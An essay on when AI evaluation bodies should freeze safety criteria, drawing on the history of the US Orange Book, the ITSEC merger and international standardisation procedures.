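# When to freeze AI safety criteria and when to keep iterating

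## What evaluation criteria are, and what it means to freeze them

Evaluation criteria are published requirements that an evaluator uses to judge a product or system. Governments have written them for computer security since the early 1980s, and several now run bodies that test AI systems and have begun to write criteria for those too. Such a body can publish its own criteria now and iterate, issuing revised versions as evidence comes in, or it can wait until countries agree on an international text. If it publishes, it also has to decide when to freeze the criteria, which means to stop changing the text so that developers, buyers and evaluators can rely on it.

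The United States is writing its own guidance on AI evaluation and helping to write international guidance. On 24 November 2026 its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comment on a new draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. Four months earlier, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network) had completed its first shared guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States is one of the Network's ten members.

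### What criteria do, and for whom

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a US National Research Council report on computer security, gives the fullest account of what criteria are for. Criteria give everyone a common language for describing security and an objective basis for checking it. Developers learn what to build from them, and can use a good rating to set their product apart. Buyers can put a rating in a request for proposals instead of listing every requirement, and can rely on an independent evaluation instead of the seller's word. Evaluators get faster at judging products as they see more built to the same rating. *Computers at Risk* warns that these goals partly conflict, so every set of criteria favours some users over others.

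None of this works unless people can read the text. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using the framework. The framework may still be useful to the agencies and companies that have seen it, but an outside developer cannot build a model to meet it and a buyer cannot cite it in a contract.

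Most criteria cover both functionality and assurance. Functionality is the set of protections a product has, such as a login screen that checks a user's password. Assurance is the grounds for confidence that those protections work, such as an independent review of the login code. A buyer can see functionality but usually not assurance. The National Research Council illustrated the difference with two painted picnic tables that look identical, although one is built from pressure-treated lumber and the other from untreated lumber.

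Evaluators also have trouble seeing it, because computer systems are too complex to test exhaustively. Security criteria have therefore relied on indirect evidence: how the developer worked, what it documented, and who had access to the code. The committee pointed out that two identical products could receive different assurance ratings because only one came with the paperwork. This affects when to freeze criteria, because assurance requirements reflect what evaluators knew how to check when they wrote them, and that knowledge can go out of date even if the protections people want stay the same.

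Bundled criteria combine fixed sets of functions and assurance into a few ratings. The standard example is the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria of 1983, in which a "B2" product had to meet one prescribed set of both. Bundling helps buyers who could not put together a sensible combination themselves. It also concentrates demand on a few targets, so developers can spread the cost of an evaluation over more customers. But it makes criteria rigid, because developers get no credit for anything they offer outside the bundle, and new kinds of protection are hard to fit into existing ratings. The committee concluded that future criteria should be somewhat less bundled, with optional guidelines for inexperienced buyers.

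### Three things that can freeze separately

A set of criteria has at least three layers, and a body can freeze any one of them without the others:

- the vocabulary and reporting format: what the terms mean, and what an evaluator must disclose about a test
- the test method: which tasks to run, how many times, with what tools
- the pass mark or threshold: the result at which a product passes, or at which a model needs extra safeguards

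Current AI texts mostly concern the method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. NIST's stated reason was that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The Network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), also covers how to run such tests, but not how to interpret the results. Countries that follow it could produce comparable scores and still disagree about which scores are acceptable. Another NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), fixes even less. It sets out four stages by which an organisation designs its own assessment, and lets the organisation choose the tests.

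*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, recommends settling safety thresholds within a small group of like-minded countries because such standards reflect the members' values and appetite for risk. More evidence about AI systems would narrow disagreements over thresholds but might not end them, which is a reason to leave thresholds until last.

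Changing some layers later is also more disruptive than changing others. If a body moves its threshold, it can usually compare old results with the new one. If it changes the method, it has to rerun the tests or give up the comparison with earlier products. If it changes its vocabulary, old reports can become hard to understand. This suggests settling the terms and reporting format early and keeping the threshold open longest, although developers may care most about the threshold because they have to meet it.

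### From a national draft to an international standard

A national draft is the least formal level. An agency writes it, invites comments and decides for itself what to change, without a vote. A national standard is more formal. A national standards body, such as Britain's BSI, takes a proposal through drafting, consultation and approval. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes the same six broad stages for national and international bodies, though the details vary.

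The highest level is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. A national standards body can propose its own text as a starting point, and each country votes through its national body. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, companies and civil society groups cannot vote themselves, but the national body is supposed to gather their views and reflect the balance in its vote.

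ISO and IEC share a rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), which sets the periods and majorities for the international route. In Europe, the *CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations* (2026) set the majorities. CEN gives the length of the public consultation, called the Enquiry, and CEN's *Formal Vote* gives the length of the final ballot.

| Stage | ISO/IEC | CEN |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week vote, or 8 if the committee's chair shortens it; two-thirds of participating countries that vote, and four or five countries that supply experts | 4-week vote, or up to 8 in exceptional cases |
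| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for countries to comment | The committee and its working group settle the draft |
| Enquiry | 12-week vote; two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week vote with public comment; 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voters' combined population |
| Final vote | 6 weeks, same majorities as the Enquiry | 4 weeks, same majorities as the Enquiry |

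The ISO/IEC votes and comment rounds add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths. Drafting and resolving comments take up most of the remaining time. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year.

CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* reports that drafting an ordinary European Standard took an average of 2.6 years in 2024, or 2.7 when the text built on ISO/IEC work. Harmonised standards take longer. These are European Standards that, once the EU cites them in its Official Journal, give those who follow them a presumption of compliance with the law. Drafting one took 3.1 years, or 4.4 when it built on ISO/IEC work. The European Commission's request took another 1.7 years before drafting, and the steps between drafting and citation took 1.2. The whole process averaged 6.1 years. CEN and CENELEC published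 these numbers to rebut a claim in the European Parliament that standards take eight years, and they had an interest in showing that about half of the delay is outside their control. However, the 6.1-year total comes from the Commission's evaluation.

Both organisations are trying to speed up. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the shorter votes will begin in the last quarter of 2026, and from early 2027 a draft that passes its Enquiry without technical changes will go straight to publication. The three CEN votes in the table take only 20 weeks in total, so much larger savings would have to come from drafting and the legal checks on harmonised standards.

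Once work on a European standard starts, the national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC also accept a "standstill", which bars them from publishing a new or revised national standard on the same subject without permission. The *CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations* require the governing technical board to grant or refuse permission within five months. After publication, as CEN and CENELEC's *European Standards* explains, every member must adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A government institute that tests AI models is not a member, so it can keep publishing its own guidance, but it cannot count on its country's standards body to turn that guidance into a national standard.

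### How a frozen text still changes

ISO and IEC have an official form of freeze. Each document carries a "stability date", and users can expect the text to stay the same until then. For the first edition of a standard, this period lasts at most five years. Before it ends, a committee reviews the document and confirms, revises, amends or withdraws it. Each confirmation can add up to twelve years, and the committee can confirm a standard any number of times. It can also start a revision early, so the date is closer to a statement of intent than a guarantee. CEN and CENELEC review their standards within five years of publication.

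Between revisions, users run into cases that the drafters did not foresee. An interpretation is an official ruling on how a published requirement applies to a particular case. For example, a laboratory might ask whether a rule to log every login covers failed attempts. ISO and IEC call these rulings clarifications. The responsible group must answer within four weeks of accepting a request, and its answer may not add or change requirements. This limit guards against what security evaluators came to call criteria creep, in which interpretations expand the requirements while the published text stays the same.

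A body that wants people to use its criteria before it is sure of them can issue a provisional version with a stated date or condition for review. One example is the ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. Its users know from the start that it will lapse after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document, whereas a full standard can be reconfirmed indefinitely.

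CEN and CENELEC are now piloting something similar. KAN's *European Agile Specification* describes a document that a committee would publish as soon as it considered the content safe, stable and robust enough, and would then keep revising, with a review at least every three years. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, objects that the process skips the public enquiry and so loses legitimacy and practical feedback. It wants only full standards to carry the presumption of legal compliance. CEN and CENELEC concede in *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* that a full European Standard may not suit technology that is still unstable, partly because every member has to adopt the result. Both points seem right to me, since publishing early gets a text into use, but skipping the enquiry leaves out people who might have found its faults.

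### Two choices, four combinations

The question of whether to publish or wait combines two separate choices. The text can be national or international, and it can be either fixed, so that users can plan around it for years, or revisable, so that its authors can change it as they learn.

| | Fixed | Revisable |
|---|---|---|
| **National** | The Orange Book (United States, 1983) | NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations (United States, 2026) |
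| **International** | The Common Criteria, as an ISO/IEC standard (1999) | The Network's guidance on AI evaluation (2026) |

The differences between the table's columns are a matter of degree. The Common Criteria, which grew out of the American and European security criteria, have had later editions, but countries had to agree again on each one. A single set of criteria can also fall into more than one column, for example by combining an international vocabulary that rarely changes with a national threshold that changes often.

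The main benefit of an international text is that it could lead to mutual recognition, an agreement by which countries accept each other's evaluation results. A US agency could then buy an operating system based on a German evaluation, and the developer would pay for one evaluation instead of two. A common text is not enough to secure such an agreement, because ratings depend partly on the evaluator's judgement, and a government may distrust foreign evaluators even when it accepts their rules. American officials told the National Research Council that recognition might be feasible at the lower security ratings but not at the higher ones. A national body that waits for an international text may therefore wait years and still have to repeat the most sensitive tests itself.

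Learning from past criteria requires asking the same questions about each: who fixed the text, on what evidence, how anyone could change it afterwards, and what followed. The evidence available at the time matters because a weakness nobody could have known about is a different failure from one that critics had already pointed out. The means of change matter because a right to revise is worth little if nobody can afford to use it. Criteria known to be poor may persist because changing them costs too much, which is called lock-in. The National Research Council weighed that cost in 1991. It wanted less bundled criteria, but American companies had invested heavily in products that met the existing ones, so it recommended keeping elements of the old text and adding to them.

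## The Orange Book, fixed in 1983

By 1991, American companies had invested in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book after its cover. A small group from the US Defense Department and its contractors wrote the criteria between 1979 and 1983. The department made them mandatory for its agencies in 1985, and evaluators used them until the late 1990s.

Two people who worked on the Orange Book have written its history. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* is by Schaefer, who helped write the book and was also chief scientist at the government's evaluation center. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* is by Lipner, who reviewed the drafts while working for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment. They agree on most of the facts but reach different verdicts.

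### Why the Defense Department wanted criteria

By the late 1960s many people could use one computer at the same time. The armed forces wanted to keep classified files on such machines, sometimes while people without security clearances were using them. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, flew mostly unclassified missions but occasionally had to classify one. An expert panel concluded in 1970 that existing technology could not safely separate users with clearances from users without them.

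Testing did not make operating systems secure. During the 1970s, teams of hired attackers nearly always broke into the systems they tried. Vendors patched the holes, but the patches usually opened new ones. If a team found nothing, it had only run out of time or ideas, and a new team could generally break in within a couple of weeks. The Orange Book therefore put so much weight on assurance from careful design as well as from testing.

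At first the department paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria that commercial computer companies could build to. In 1981 it set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA). The Center would evaluate products for free and publish a list of those that passed, which government buyers could use.

### From seven levels to a final draft

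Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, worked out the first detailed version at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the department. It had seven levels. Level 0 meant no evidence of protection, and many recent commercial systems would probably have reached level 1. Level 4 required mathematical proofs about a system's design, level 5 added proofs about its program, and level 6 extended the proofs to the machine code and hardware. Nibaldi acknowledged that level 6 was beyond what anyone expected to be possible in the 1980s.

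Nibaldi expected the criteria to "grow and mature" as people learned more about protection. The proposal therefore described what a system had to achieve without prescribing how to build it. If a new threat appeared, the authors could add another level.

The group that turned this proposal into the Orange Book first had to decide how to structure the criteria. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed letting developers pick requirements from a menu to suit each product's use. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, wanted to keep a few ordered levels. He argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs. With ordered levels, an officer could look up the level an application needed and buy anything on the list that met it.

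Schell won, which is why the Orange Book was bundled. The group also wanted to prevent anyone from weakening the scheme later, so it copied the style of bond ratings, with four divisions from D up to A and higher numbers for stronger classes. Because B1 was the lowest class in division B, nobody could later insert a weaker one below it.

The Center released the first public draft on 24 May 1982 and planned to publish the final text that October. Comments filled file drawers. Many reviewers complained about imprecise language, and potential buyers wanted each class to be self-contained so they could copy it into a contract. Some developers lobbied for wording that would help their own products, but they also helped remove requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to meet. Further drafts followed in November 1982 and January 1983. Sheila Brand, who led the standards work, settled the last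 open issues, and the Center published the Orange Book on 15 August 1983, ten months late.

The Center was already evaluating products during this period. Vendors at first insisted that their contracts and evaluation reports name the draft they were working to, but later realised that a rating against a draft would look like a failure to meet the real requirements. This is good evidence that vendors wanted a fixed text, because they paid to redesign products whenever the draft changed.

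### The classes and mandatory access control

The main dividing line in the Orange Book is between divisions C and B, and it depends on two kinds of access control. Under discretionary access control, people who have access to a file can decide who else gets it. Under mandatory access control, the system labels every file and user session, for example as "Secret", and enforces rules that ordinary users cannot override.

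Mandatory control has two basic rules. A user may read only files at or below their own clearance, and a program may not copy information into a file with a lower label. The second rule protects against programs that misuse their user's access. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance runs a game that someone has tampered with. Under discretionary control, the game could copy the officer's Secret files into a file that anyone can read, because the officer has permission to open both, but mandatory control blocks the copy.

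The table shows the main additions at each class, with the examples from the May 1982 draft. The "trusted computing base" is the hardware and software that enforces the security rules.

| Class | Main additions | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the product failed its evaluation | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can limit who reads or changes their files | Unix |
| C2 | A log traces actions to individuals; new files contain no leftover data | RACF and ACF2, security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
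| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control for a defined set of users and files | A mainframe system, GCOS, with labels added |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything outside the trusted base; a search for hidden channels | Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell |
| B3 | A trusted base that checks every access and is simple enough to analyse fully | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | Same functions as B3, plus mathematical proof that the design follows the security policy | Four systems, including Honeywell's SCOMP |

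The Orange Book uses the term "covert channel" for a hidden way to leak information without copying a file. For example, one program could repeatedly fill and empty a disk while another watches for the "disk full" message and reads the pattern as a code.

The Orange Book's classes were meant to move vendors toward stronger systems in stages. Nibaldi had required mandatory control at every level above 1, but few commercial products had it, so classes C1 and C2, which did not require it, gave vendors a starting point. Staff at the Center called B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to pass at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the stronger systems that the armed forces wanted.

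### What the authors took out

The 1982 draft also had a class A2, which required proof that the program itself matched the verified design. The draft named no example and described the class as far beyond the state of the art. Class A2 was still in the drafts in January 1983, but the published Orange Book omitted it because it would have had to be redefined if such proofs ever became practical. A short section called "Beyond Class A1" replaced it, describing what higher assurance might involve.

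This was a sensible limit on what to freeze, since nobody knew how to meet or check A2, but it left the scale with no rating above A1. In 1991 the National Research Council pointed to LOCK, a government-funded system designed to exceed A1, which could get no credit for the extra security. The council thought it might be time to add an A2 class, and noted that earlier proposals had produced no results. At least one government contract had asked for an A2 product so that the purchase would not become obsolete.

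Schell had suggested tying each class to an existing product or project as an example, so that readers could see what the requirements meant in practice. According to Lipner, the Center also dropped these examples from a later internal draft and never restored them. Schaefer says only that they "got forgotten along the way".

Several of them would not have passed. Standard Unix let a file's owner set permissions for the owner, one group and everyone else. Schaefer says this would have fallen short of C2 on any system with more than a few users. The wording of C2 was confusing because it gave "self/group/public controls" as an example of an acceptable mechanism but also required the ability to include or exclude a single user.

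KVM/370, one of the A1 examples, did worse. It divided one mainframe into several virtual computers and kept them strictly apart. However, its trusted base could not identify which person inside a virtual computer had opened a file, so it would have failed requirements at C1 and C2. Because a product had to meet every requirement of its class and all lower classes, KVM/370 would have received a D despite its design.

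Checking each example against the draft wording line by line would probably have exposed these conflicts before August 1983, in time to change either the requirement or the example. Once the examples were gone, evaluators had only the wording to work from.

### How the text froze

The August 1983 edition was the Center's own publication. To make it binding across the Defense Department, the Center needed the agreement of the armed services and other agencies, and they had many objections. Some thought a standard would stifle research. Others worried about computers built into weapons and other equipment. Parts of the intelligence community said the labels did not match their own system of compartments, and one agency wanted a new class, C3. More than one wanted the whole document to be optional, because nobody had officially confirmed a threat.

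Evaluators were finding problems in the text at the same time. Before August 1983, the Center could fix such problems once its own managers and staff agreed. Afterwards, Schaefer writes, top managers allowed no changes based only on what the Center itself had learned. They wanted to consolidate agreement on the existing wording and feared that reopening it would delay the standard. Schaefer found "defending criteria we knew to be flawed" painful, but the account does not separate the flaws staff knew about by 1985 from those they found later.

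The text changed a little before it became a standard. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of differences between the two editions, includes a complete rewrite of the rule on leftover data. The new edition also added "other security relevant events" to the events a system must log, and replaced "tamperproof" with "tamper resistant". The classes stayed the same, and the agency that wanted C3 did not get it. So the freeze still allowed edits that the agencies would accept, but the Center could no longer correct the text on its own authority.

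Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, signed the new edition of the standard on 26 December 1985. In its foreword, the Department of Defense (1985) made the criteria mandatory for technical security evaluations by its own agencies. It also encouraged proposals for revision and promised to review them regularly. But Lipner's history, which runs to 2014, mentions no later edition, and the December 1985 edition is the one NIST now lists, as outdated and of historical interest only.

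The managers froze the criteria because, without the status of a standard, the Center's ratings would have had no official place in procurement, and vendors would have had less reason to seek them. Agreement took more than two years even with the wording nearly fixed. The drawback of the freeze was that any later correction would have to go back through the same agencies.

### RACF: the model that failed

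RACF was IBM's security add-on for its primary mainframe operating system. The 1982 draft named it as an example of C2, and it was one of the first products to complete an evaluation under the published criteria. In 1984 the Center gave it a C1, a rating no other product ever received.

Lipner and Schaefer disagree about the reason. Lipner recalls that discussion at the time centred on object reuse, the rule that a newly created file must not contain data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought wiping old data would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing product, included the protection and received a C2 at about the same time. Lipner adds that the available documents do not give the official reason, and that IBM should have seen this particular problem from reading the Orange Book.

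Schaefer attributes the C1 rating to audit, the log of who did what. IBM knew that some customers wanted to switch the log off to improve performance, so RACF failed the requirement it was supposed to illustrate. Schaefer presented the certificate to IBM in person and remembers being more embarrassed than IBM's representative was.

Schaefer was closer to the decision, but both accounts are recollections from many years later. They could also both be right, since a product that lacked either protection would fail C2. In either version, IBM had made a trade-off for speed that the authors did not notice when they chose RACF as their model.

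### Interpretations and criteria creep

After the text was frozen, evaluators still had to decide what it meant. They often asked the authors, who discovered that they disagreed with one another about wording they had all thought was clear. Dan Edwards and Mario Tinto, who ran standards and product evaluation at the Center, decided that evaluators should document their decisions and treat them like case law, so that similar products would be evaluated similarly.

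Many of the questions were basic:

- Could a C2 system contain any files or other objects that its access controls did not cover?
- Was a message channel between two programs a "named object", and therefore subject to access control and logging?
- How far did login and logging rules apply to operators who worked in the machine room and could physically handle the disks?

Each formal interpretation went through rounds of proposal, review, comment and revision, which took weeks to years. Meanwhile, a vendor might have to choose between two designs, knowing the wrong choice would be very expensive to reverse. The evaluation team could not safely advise the vendor, because a later interpretation might contradict the advice. Some evaluations stalled for so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor cancelled the product.

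The rulings also caused criteria creep. Schaefer writes that interpretations always seemed to add requirements instead of just clarifying existing ones. According to *Evaluating Systems*, a set of UC Davis course slides, the requirements for a class became the published text plus every applicable interpretation. A product that would have passed at C2 in 1985 might have failed a few years later.

For classes C2 and B1, the Orange Book required two manuals, a record of tests and a fairly short description of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on extensive design documents even for these classes, saying they could not otherwise understand the products well enough. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use.

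Lipner found further evidence in an online forum where evaluators and vendors discussed the criteria. An entry from March 1988, which Lipner quotes to illustrate the evaluators' outlook, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The 1985 edition defined a security relevant event more narrowly, as an attempt to change the system's security state or violate its policy. Vendors could plan for that definition much more easily than for whatever evaluators might feel was relevant.

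The evaluators had some reason for their position. They were trying to apply vague wording consistently, and a lenient ruling for one vendor would have become a precedent for the rest. Many were recent graduates with less experience than the developers they were judging, which probably made them more cautious. Legal concerns also discouraged them from giving vendors direct advice. Schaefer blames much of the trouble on the Orange Book's authors, who treated the glossary as an afterthought and asked neither contract lawyers nor experienced procurement officers to review the text.

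The authors also never said which requirements mattered most. They privately thought, for instance, that tracing individual users mattered more in a system with mandatory controls than in one with only discretionary controls. Schaefer believes that writing these priorities down would have avoided many disputes and perhaps produced more A1 systems.

By the time a product passed evaluation, its vendor was often selling a version several releases newer, which had no rating. The Center partly remedied this with a ratings maintenance programme, which let trained vendor staff document the changes and have the Center extend the rating without a full evaluation. But the programme was meant for C2 and B1 products, and major changes could still require a new evaluation. Near the end of the Orange Book's use, the government also allowed commercial laboratories to evaluate products for a fee, and these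 evaluations took about a year.

This record suggests that the requirements kept changing after the text was frozen in 1983. Vendors had wanted fixed requirements, but the changes came through rulings that were harder to predict than a published revision would have been.

### Networks and other gaps

The Orange Book defined its classes for standalone computers. In 1991 the National Research Council found that the Center had not evaluated network software as part of any computer it had rated, even though customers would connect many of them to networks. Adding the software formally voided the rating and introduced security-critical code that no evaluator had examined.

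Part of the difficulty was technical. In a standalone computer, one trusted base controls access to every file. When that computer sends a Secret file to another, protection also depends on whether the second computer interprets the file's label correctly and enforces it, and on the software and cables in between. The council therefore rejected the common habit of calling a whole network "B1" just because its computers were rated B1.

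The Center tried to fill the gap in 1987 with the Trusted Network Interpretation, a separate book that applied the classes to networks. Schaefer and several colleagues had opposed publishing it and a similar book on databases, because people knew much less about securing networks and databases than about securing a single operating system. The results partly support their objection. The council found that the part for rating a network as a single product had little direct use, since real networks mix equipment from many suppliers, and that the rules for connecting rated products were unhelpful. Few products went through evaluation under either book.

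The Orange Book was also mainly about secrecy. Banks and other businesses often care more about integrity, or preventing unauthorised changes to data, and in 1987 Clark and Wilson published a security model built around it. A vendor who added integrity protections got no extra credit. The Center replied that it was too early to write integrity criteria because no formal mathematical model existed. The council pointed out that the Orange Book did not require products to match a formal model until B2, and most rated systems in commercial use were below that. This is a strong reply because it shows that the Center was holding new requirements to a higher standard than the ones it had already published.

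### Fifteen years of evaluations

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Some cover successive versions of the same product, and a few cover databases or network components.

| Year | C1 | C2 | B1 | B2 and above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1985 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1986 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1987 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
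| 1989 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1992 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 1995 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 1996 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1997 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1998 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1** | **32** | **28** | **15** | **76** |

By 1990, seven years after publication, the Orange Book's system of security ratings was not working. Vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2 and four, covering three products, at B1. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. That year Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because it thought the market was too small. IBM had already built a B2 system for personal computers and given it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

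Smith (2013), an engineer who worked on LOCK, says in the talk *TCSEC* that very few products ever moved to a higher level of assurance. Cost was part of the reason. LOCK's trusted base alone took 211,000 hours of work, or roughly 100 years for one person.

Demand was the larger problem. The Orange Book assumed that businesses and government offices would want mandatory access control, but by 1990 it was clear that businesses did not. Military users had trouble with it too. The Naval Research Laboratory tried using a system based on the standard model to send email between people with different clearances, and found it almost unusable. Schaefer could not even persuade most of the Center's own managers to use products from its list.

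Procurement did not work as Schell had hoped either. A procurement officer refused an Air Force request for a B2 system as anticompetitive, because only Multics qualified. Other buyers demanded A1 systems for offices where everyone had clearance for almost everything on the computer, so B1 would have been enough.

The Center then turned to the lower classes under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy behind the slogan dates from 1987, when a government committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner concludes that the initiative worked, because most major vendors put their standard operating systems through evaluation and agencies could hardly avoid buying a C2 product.

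The table only partly supports this. Vendors completed seven C2 evaluations from 1984 to 1987, seven more in the five years from 1988 to 1992, and 18 from 1993 to 1998. Since evaluations took years, the policy may have caused some of the later growth, but there was no rush to meet the deadline. The policy was also a retreat from the original aim, because C2 does not include mandatory access control.

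### Was it worth fixing?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives. It diverted researchers and vendors into mandatory controls that few customers used, and into paperwork that did little for developers. But it also made vendors take notice of security, and the basic protections of C2 are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. It eventually led to international evaluation, partly because the Center accepted only American vendors and other countries responded with their own criteria. Yet in 2014 the Center's American successor decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

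Schaefer says the evaluation process was so slow and uncertain that it drove vendors away. But Schaefer thinks the Orange Book, or something very much like it, had to appear by the 1980s, because vendors would not build secure systems without an established standard. Schaefer also defends the use of a few all-or-nothing classes, and considers the more flexible criteria that came later confusing and hard to compare.

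Both have some stake in the answer, since Schaefer helped write the criteria and Lipner worked for a vendor that lost its investment in a high-security product. Their questions also differ somewhat, with Lipner asking whether the results justified the effort and Schaefer mostly asking whether the government should have published at all.

Schaefer has the better case on whether to publish. Vendors asked for a final text and no longer wanted ratings against drafts, and the Center would not have learned much about evaluating commercial products by waiting. Schaefer says the authors learned how much they had misjudged only when they published the criteria and tried to use them.

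That same experience counts against freezing the text when they did. In August 1983 the Center had not completed any evaluations under the final wording, and the first results, including RACF's, came the following year. The Center could have published a provisional edition with a fixed review date, perhaps in 1986, and then incorporated those results, restored tested examples and added the early interpretations to the text. Vendors would still have had about three years of stability. The agencies might have resisted reopening the agreement, as the managers feared, but a review date agreed at the start would have made a revision easier to propose.

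Revising the criteria would not have rescued the higher classes, mainly because too few customers wanted them. By 1990, reviewers could at least have acknowledged this openly and moved effort from mandatory controls to the networks that customers were building.

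## Rival national criteria and their merger, 1989 to 1999

While American vendors were putting products through Orange Book evaluations, several European governments and Canada wrote their own criteria. By 1999 they and the United States had merged the rival texts into the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408.

### Why other countries wrote their own criteria

The US Center read its charter as excluding foreign vendors. A German company could build an operating system to the Orange Book's published requirements, but the Center would not rate the system. The National Research Council concluded in 1991 that this refusal had encouraged other countries to write their own criteria.

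The Orange Book's content gave other countries further reasons to write their own criteria. ECMA's *Secure Information Processing versus the Concept of Product Evaluation* (1993), a report by an association of computer manufacturers, criticized the book's restriction to American vendors, but also its focus on secrecy, its bundling of requirements and its poor fit with complete installations. So the Center probably could not have kept other countries on the Orange Book just by accepting their products.

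The refusal also hurt American companies. The largest US vendors earned much of their revenue abroad, and each new national scheme could require another evaluation, which could involve showing confidential designs to a foreign government's evaluators. The council warned that security criteria could become barriers to trade.

### How the German and British books became ITSEC

Germany and Britain each published a "Green Book" in 1989. The German criteria sorted functions into classes and assurance into levels, and rated the two independently. The British criteria for commercial products defined security controls, security objectives and a "claims language" rather than fixed classes. In the claims language, a vendor stated how its product used the controls to meet the objectives. For instance, a vendor might claim that its product logged every change to a record so that a manager could trace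 who made it.

France was also writing criteria. These countries and the Netherlands combined their work in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The British edition, the Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), gives three reasons for the merger: the countries could build on each other's experience, industry did not want different criteria in each country, and the basic concepts were already the same.

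The first draft of the merged criteria appeared in May 1990, only a year after the two Green Books. The National Research Council called the merger "remarkably easily attained". It was probably easy because the German classes and the British claims language served different purposes, and because vendors had not had time to invest much in either book.

The 1990 draft had ten functionality classes. F1 to F5 roughly copied the functions of Orange Book classes C1 to B3. The other five covered matters that the Orange Book mostly left out:

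- F6: integrity of data and programs
- F7: availability, or keeping a system running
- F8: integrity of data sent between computers
- F9: confidentiality of data sent between computers
- F10: network security, covering both integrity and confidentiality

Evaluators rated assurance separately, from E0 (inadequate) to E6. The table follows the council's summary of the draft.

| Assurance level | What it added | Nearest Orange Book class | Functions of that class |
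|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Testing | C1 | F1 |
| E2 | Control over versions and distribution | C2 | F2 |
| E3 | Evaluators see the detailed design and source code | B1 | F3 |
| E4 | A rigorous search for vulnerabilities | B2 | F4 |
| E5 | Evidence that the source code matches the detailed design | B3 | F5 |
| E6 | Mathematical models and descriptions, shown to agree | A1 | F5 |

In principle, a product could combine one of the five basic classes with any selection of F6 to F10 and any level from E1 to E6. That makes 5 × 32 × 6 = 960 possible ratings, compared with six passing grades in the Orange Book. Version 1.2, published in 1991, renamed the classes (F3 became F-B1, for instance) and presented them only as examples. A vendor could instead write its own "security target", a document setting out the threats a product should withstand and the functions that would counter them.

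This let vendors earn credit for extra protections, but it made ratings harder for buyers to compare. The council accepted that tradeoff and considered ITSEC a reasonable model of how far to unbundle. It mainly criticized ITSEC for having no weaker or stronger grades of integrity or availability in F6 to F10, and for not requiring vendors to isolate the security-relevant parts of a system from the rest.

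### Converting a rating and converting it back

Suppose the US Center has rated an operating system B1. The equivalent ITSEC rating is F3 with E3, which converts back to B1.

Now suppose the vendor adds the integrity protections of F6 and does enough extra design work to reach E5. The ITSEC rating becomes F3 and F6 with E5. To convert this into an Orange Book rating, an official must find the highest class whose function and assurance requirements the product meets. Its assurance is good enough for B3, but B2 and B3 require functions that F3 does not include, so the product is rated B1. The B1 rating also doesn't reflect the integrity protections, because no Orange Book class covers them. The council described such products as "underrated".

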